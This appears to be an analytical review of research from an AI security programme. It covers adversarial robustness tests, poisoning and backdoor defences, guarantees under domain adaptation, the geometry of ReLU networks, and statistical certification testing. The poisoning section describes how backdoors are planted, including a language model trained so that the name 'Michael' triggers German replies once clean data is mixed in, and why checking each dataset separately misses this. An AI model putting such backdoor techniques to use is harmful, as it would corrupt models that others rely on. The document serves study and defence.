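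Without good tests, nobody can tell which defences work. Judging by the original figures, a company would have preferred defensive distillation, at 95%, to the network trained on adversarial examples, at 48%, but only the latter held up. The two figures may not come from the same kind of images, but choosing distillation would have been a serious mistake on any of them. Better tests do not themselves make a model more robust, however. FMN leaves a network as vulnerable as before, and JKU lists protection against attacks, not just their measurement, among the module's challenges.

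The reply seems right, and the Cagliari group deserves credit for publishing the failure of its own detector. But the reply justifies using the tests only to reject bad models, so a company that receives a shared model still needs some other reason to trust it if it passes.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning is harder to test for, because a poisoned model can behave normally until the attacker wants it to fail. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds in their survey. Indiscriminate poisoning increases errors overall, so a recipient may notice it in an ordinary accuracy check. Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Ordinary test data don't contain the trigger, so accuracy looks normal.

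The survey covers more than 70 defences, but many need the training data or control over training. The recipient of a shared model has neither and can only inspect the model, try to repair it or screen its inputs. Some inspection methods resemble a robustness test in that they search for one small pattern that changes the answer for many inputs at once, because such a pattern may be the trigger.

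How well these methods work is uncertain. Researchers had tested about fifty defences against patches, but only eleven against triggers that form a meaningful part of the image, and only about a sixth against more than one kind of trigger. The survey also recommends more tests with attacks that adapt to the defence. Several of the flawed robustness tests did not include such attacks.

The owner of the source data has more options. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), another paper with S3AI funding, shows that a model has to become considerably more complex to learn a backdoor. Stronger regularization keeps the model simple, and with some settings the model stayed accurate on clean images while largely ignoring the trigger. The range of suitable settings shrinks as the attacker poisons more of the data or makes the trigger more visible. These findings are useful for designing a model and fit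 the module's plan to build security in from the start, but they do not yet provide a complete defence.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on another apparent safeguard, checking a dataset by training a model on it alone. It shows that poisoned data can seem harmless until somebody adds clean data. The researchers told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. A copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the name, the model answered 72% of prompts with "Michael" in German, and no other prompts.

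The effect also appeared in a small classifier for MNIST digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label 7. After training without clean versions of these digits, the classifier misclassified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. When every example of a task contains the trigger, nothing in the training data links the odd behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task.

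Companies that pool their data may therefore miss a backdoor that appears only in the combined set if they check each contribution separately. The experiments mixed poisoned and clean data in one round of training, so they don't show whether the same thing happens when a company receives a finished model and trains it further on its own clean data.

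## What can be guaranteed about a shared model's behaviour on new data?

A shared model can fail on new data even if nobody attacks it or tampers with its training. Some of S3AI's mathematicians addressed this problem by deriving limits on the errors a model makes when it moves from one company's data to another's. Others studied the geometry of ReLU networks to describe exactly what such a network computes. These are neural networks built from units that output the larger of zero and a weighted sum.

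### Choosing a model without labels

If the second plastics manufacturer has not yet labelled any recordings from its new production line, it can still adapt the fault detector through unsupervised domain adaptation, which combines labelled source data with unlabelled target data. Many such methods add a penalty during training to favour features that look alike in both domains. If the penalty is too weak, the detector depends on peculiarities of the old machines. If it is too strong, the detector loses information that distinguishes good parts from faulty ones. Developers normally try several strengths and keep the one with the fewest errors on labelled test data, but the manufacturer has no labelled target data to test on.

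Choosing a model by its errors on the source data can select the wrong one. Suppose the source has 1,000 labelled recordings, 800 from machines running cold and 200 from machines running hot, while the new line runs hot 80% of the time. Importance weighting corrects for this difference by weighting each source example by its kind's share of the target data divided by its share of the source data. Each cold recording gets a weight of 20/80 = 0.25, and each hot one gets 80/20 = 4.

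| | Errors on 800 cold recordings | Errors on 200 hot recordings | Ordinary error rate | Weighted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 40 | 5.6% | 16.4% |
| Model B | 64 | 16 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Model A looks better on the source data, but on the new line it would make about twice as many errors as model B.

This correction depends on two assumptions. The first, covariate shift, is that the mix of inputs may change but the right answer for a given input stays the same. If a sudden drop in pressure indicated a fault on the old machines, it must also indicate one on the new line. The second, a bounded density ratio, is that the weights have an upper limit. If the first firm never ran its machines hot, no weighting of its data can show how a model behaves at high temperatures.

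### Combining the candidates

The obvious use of the weights is to pick the single model with the lowest weighted error. Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, combine all the candidates instead. If one model always predicts a value 2 too high and another 2 too low, half of each gives the exact answer, which neither gives alone. Their method, which S3AI helped to fund, has five steps:

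1. Train several models with different settings.
2. Estimate the weight of every source example, by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs.
3. Measure how much the models' outputs overlap on the target data, which requires no labels.
4. Measure how well each model's outputs match the source labels, using the weights.
5. Solve a set of linear equations for the share of each model in the combination, so as to minimise the estimated squared error on the target.

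The guarantee concerns excess error, the squared error beyond what even the best conceivable predictor would make. For n source examples and m target examples, both sufficiently large, the following holds with probability 1 − δ:

excess error of the computed combination ≤ 2 × excess error of the best combination + C · log(1/δ) · (1/n + 1/m)

Finding the best combination would require target labels. If the best combination has an excess error of 0.03, the upper limit on the method's excess error approaches 0.06 as the data grow. The theorem gives no value for C, so a company can't calculate the limit for its own dataset. If all the candidates are poor, the best combination may be poor too, and the method could do even worse.

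The proof also treats the estimated weights as exact. *Adaptive learning of density ratios in RKHS* (Zellinger, Kindermann and Pereverzyev, 2023) addresses this gap by proving how fast the error of such estimates can fall as the data grow. S3AI's support for the paper is unconfirmed.

Dinu and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, with eleven techniques for domain adaptation and 16,680 trained models. These are the average accuracies on five of the datasets:

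| Dataset | No adaptation | Single model with lowest weighted error | Majority vote | Weighted combination | Best single model, chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Reviews (product ratings) | 76.7% | 77.2% | 78.7% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| Sleep-EDF (sleep stages) | 65.5% | 70.0% | 72.9% | 73.7% | 71.2% |
| UCI-HAR (physical activity) | 77.0% | 77.4% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
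| HHAR (physical activity) | 73.2% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| WISDM (physical activity) | 73.6% | 73.6% | 76.8% | 76.4% | 77.1% |

The combination beats the weighted choice of a single model by 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points. On three datasets it also beats the best single model, which no method that selects one model could do. But a simple majority vote, which uses no weights and has no guarantee, comes within 1.6 points of the combination on every dataset and beats it on two. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining models rather than from weighting them. The weights may matter more when many candidates are bad, since Dinu and colleagues found their method less sensitive to inaccurate models than the simpler methods.

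The method is hard to apply to shared models in practice because it needs inputs from both domains and the source labels, and a company that receives only a model has no source data. The two data owners might run the calculation on encrypted data. They could also use noisy copies of the kind that Kumar's method produces, but the theorem does not cover the errors that the noise would add.

An earlier method avoids both assumptions behind importance weighting. *The balancing principle for parameter choice in distance-regularized domain adaptation* (Zellinger, Shepeleva and colleagues, 2021), also funded by S3AI, adapts a rule from inverse problems to choose the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty shrinks the distance between the source and target features, which developers can measure, but may increase errors from lost information, which they can't measure without labels. The rule therefore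 compares the models' predictions on the unlabelled target data. A penalty passes if its model's predictions differ from those of each model trained under a weaker penalty by no more than a limit proportional to the weaker model's feature distance. The rule picks the strongest penalty that passes.

On Amazon Reviews this gave an average error of 23%, against 26% for the weighted choice and 22% for the best choice made with target labels. The guarantee is much weaker. It limits the error only up to a constant factor, and with the researchers' constants the limit stays above 100% unless the penalty reduces the feature distance to less than a ninth of its original value. Zellinger and colleagues acknowledge that such limits are often loose in practice.

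Both methods need the source data during adaptation, so neither gives a guarantee to a company that receives only the finished model.

### The pieces of a ReLU network

A company that receives a finished model can at least study the model itself. For example, a tiny network with two ReLU units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1). Each unit is either off (0) or on (1), and the two states together determine which formula gives the output.

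| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 |
| x between 0 and 1 | x | 0 | x | 10 |
| x above 1 | x | x − 1 | 1 | 11 |

The two units split the line into three pieces, called linear regions, and the output is a straight line on each. Larger networks split high-dimensional space in the same way. Inside one region, the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated with the same division as for a linear classifier. The difficulty is that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

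*Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser, 2022) cites earlier evidence that very large or endless linear regions can be prone to adversarial examples. In an endless region, a network's output can keep rising far from the training data, as max(0, x) does as x increases. S3AI's support for this paper is unconfirmed.

Researchers often measure a network's complexity by its number of linear regions. *Tessellation-Filtering ReLU Neural Networks* (Moser, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2022), which credits S3AI, shows that this measure can be misleading. Checking whether every number in a list is positive takes one yes-or-no decision per number, but if a ReLU network does this by calculating the minimum, its number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

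They measure the shape of the decision boundary instead. A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc. Their measure counts "notches", roughly the dents and bulges that keep the boundary from being convex. Two networks that draw the same boundary have the same number of notches, even if one is deep and the other shallow.

Moser and colleagues analyse a network near a chosen input by separating the network into a set of flat cuts, which divide the space into cells (a tessellation), and a logical rule that determines which cells belong to a class. The rule is a tessellation-filtering network, which can merge cells but adds no new cuts. For example, let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the amounts by which pressure, temperature and speed exceed their limits, or zero for readings within their limits. Then min(y₁, y₂ + y₃) is zero if the pressure is within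 its limit or if both other readings are within theirs. A simpler rule would give a smoother boundary, which could help to prune a network.

The paper's examples are hand-built functions, not trained networks. Calculating the cuts for a whole network is infeasible, so Moser and colleagues recommend analysing only the top two or three layers. They hope this analysis will help explain why some models are easy to fool, but they did not test whether fewer notches make a model safer.

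### How many terms, and how many layers?

Every ReLU network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. Koutschan, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity*, partly funded by S3AI, studied how simply one can write such a function. With n inputs, one can always write it by adding and subtracting maxima of at most n + 1 linear terms each. For one input, two terms are enough:

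max(0, x, 2x − 1) = max(0, x) + max(x, 2x − 1) − x

At x = 2, both sides equal 3. Wang and Sun had already proved in 2005 that n + 1 terms are enough, and they suspected that fewer would not be. Koutschan and colleagues confirmed this by proving that max(0, x₁, …, xₙ) cannot be written using maxima of n or fewer terms. They also gave an algorithm for the conversion, which reduced 49 maxima to seven in one example with two inputs but increased the number from three to five in another.

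The number of terms once seemed to determine how deep a network must be. A network can find the largest of several numbers by comparing them in pairs at each layer and keeping the larger of each pair. For n + 1 numbers this takes log₂(n + 1) layers, rounded up, which is ten layers for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. Ten layers are therefore enough for any piecewise linear function of the image, and mathematicians conjectured that some functions need all ten.

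Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture with a construction needing only eight layers for 784 inputs. The best formula reported in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (August 2026) needs five. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (October 2026) settled the question by proving that two hidden layers are always enough. One layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range to any desired accuracy, but *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) explicitly distinguishes this from matching a function exactly everywhere.

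Koutschan and colleagues' theorem remains true, but the number of terms no longer indicates how deep a network needs to be. The practical consequences are small for now. The two-layer theorem puts no limit on the number of units, so a two-layer copy of a deep network might be far too wide to build. It also does not show that shallow networks learn as well as deep ones.

### Folds

Depth still affects the way in which trained networks divide up their inputs. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, which credits S3AI more than a year after the module ended, follow a straight line from one input to another and record which units switch on or off. Their measure is

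folding = 1 − (largest number of units that differ from the start) / (total number of switches)

In the two-unit network above, a line from x = −1 to x = 2 passes through the states 00, 10 and 11. There are two switches, and at the end both units differ from their starting states, so the folding is zero. If a deeper network went through 00, 10 and back to 00, there would also be two switches, but at most one unit would differ from its starting state at any point, so the folding would be ½. The network would treat two separate stretches of the line in the same way, like a sheet of paper folded onto itself. Folds need at least two hidden layers, because a unit in the first layer can switch only once along a straight line.

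The researchers trained networks on MNIST, each with 60 hidden units arranged in two to ten layers. Among the networks that trained well, deeper ones had stronger folds, with a correlation of 0.987. Networks that trained badly had weaker folds. The correlation comes from the single random starting point that gave the best results, and from at most six network shapes, so it is weak evidence that folding helps a model cope with new data. The researchers present this link as a hypothesis and leave the effect of adversarial examples on folding to future work.

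A follow-up, *The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025), extends the measure to other kinds of unit and proposes a form of regularization that encourages folding. More folding may accompany good performance without causing it, so the proposal needs an experiment that increases folding and then checks the errors on new data.

### Which results limit errors in use?

Only S3AI's two transfer results limit a model's errors on new data. They limit the average error over the target domain, so they can't guarantee the answer for any individual part. The work on notches, maxima and folds describes the model.

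A full map of the fault detector's linear regions would show which readings it accepts, but not whether it is right to accept them. Somebody would still have to find out which of the accepted parts are faulty. Engineers could use the map to guarantee a requirement that they can state purely in terms of inputs and outputs, such as "never accept a part made above this pressure". A program could check every region against that requirement, although such proofs are computationally hard in general. None of the S3AI papers on geometry includes such a check.

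Some of the module's researchers think trust has to come from testing. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act for demanding extensive documentation but setting no testable requirements. Bernhard Nessler of SCCH and Sepp Hochreiter of JKU had each co-written one of the two transfer papers. Thomas Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company that could benefit from mandatory testing.

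They argue that nobody can predict analytically what a large network will learn, so its quality has to be measured, much as medical trials measure the effect of a drug. They require a definition of the field of use that is precise enough to draw random samples from, minimum performance levels based on the risks, and a test on fresh random samples. They reject fixed test sets for certification because information about them would sooner or later leak into training. They also reject the idea that a "representative" training set ensures fair or accurate results.

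Such a test gives a numerical bound on the error rate, which the transfer theorems do not. If a detector makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen parts, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. This result requires neither covariate shift nor knowledge of the network's geometry, but the test needs many labels. At the same confidence level, 30 parts without an error show only that the rate is below about 10%, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 parts without an error.

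The result also applies only to the tested model in the tested field of use. If the first manufacturer has its detector certified and the second adapts it to another machine, the adapted detector needs a new test. Nessler and colleagues accept that random samples can't measure the risk from attackers, who choose unusual inputs on purpose. They also accept that certification can't yet handle differences between the training data and the field of use.

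*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a more general objection, that tests can reveal defects but can't prove their absence. Verification can prove that for traditional systems but, according to the paper, not for AI. This seems too sweeping, since Nessler and colleagues mention methods for verifying neural networks in special cases where engineers can specify the required behaviour formally. But the objection holds for a fault detector, because nobody can write down a formula for "faulty".

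Testing should decide whether a model goes into use, but theory can leave more labelled data for the test. An example used to choose a model can't also test it independently. With the aggregation method and access to the source data, the second manufacturer could build its detector without any target labels and keep every label it later collects for the test. It would still need a separate test against attacks and, for rare faults, far more than a few dozen labels.
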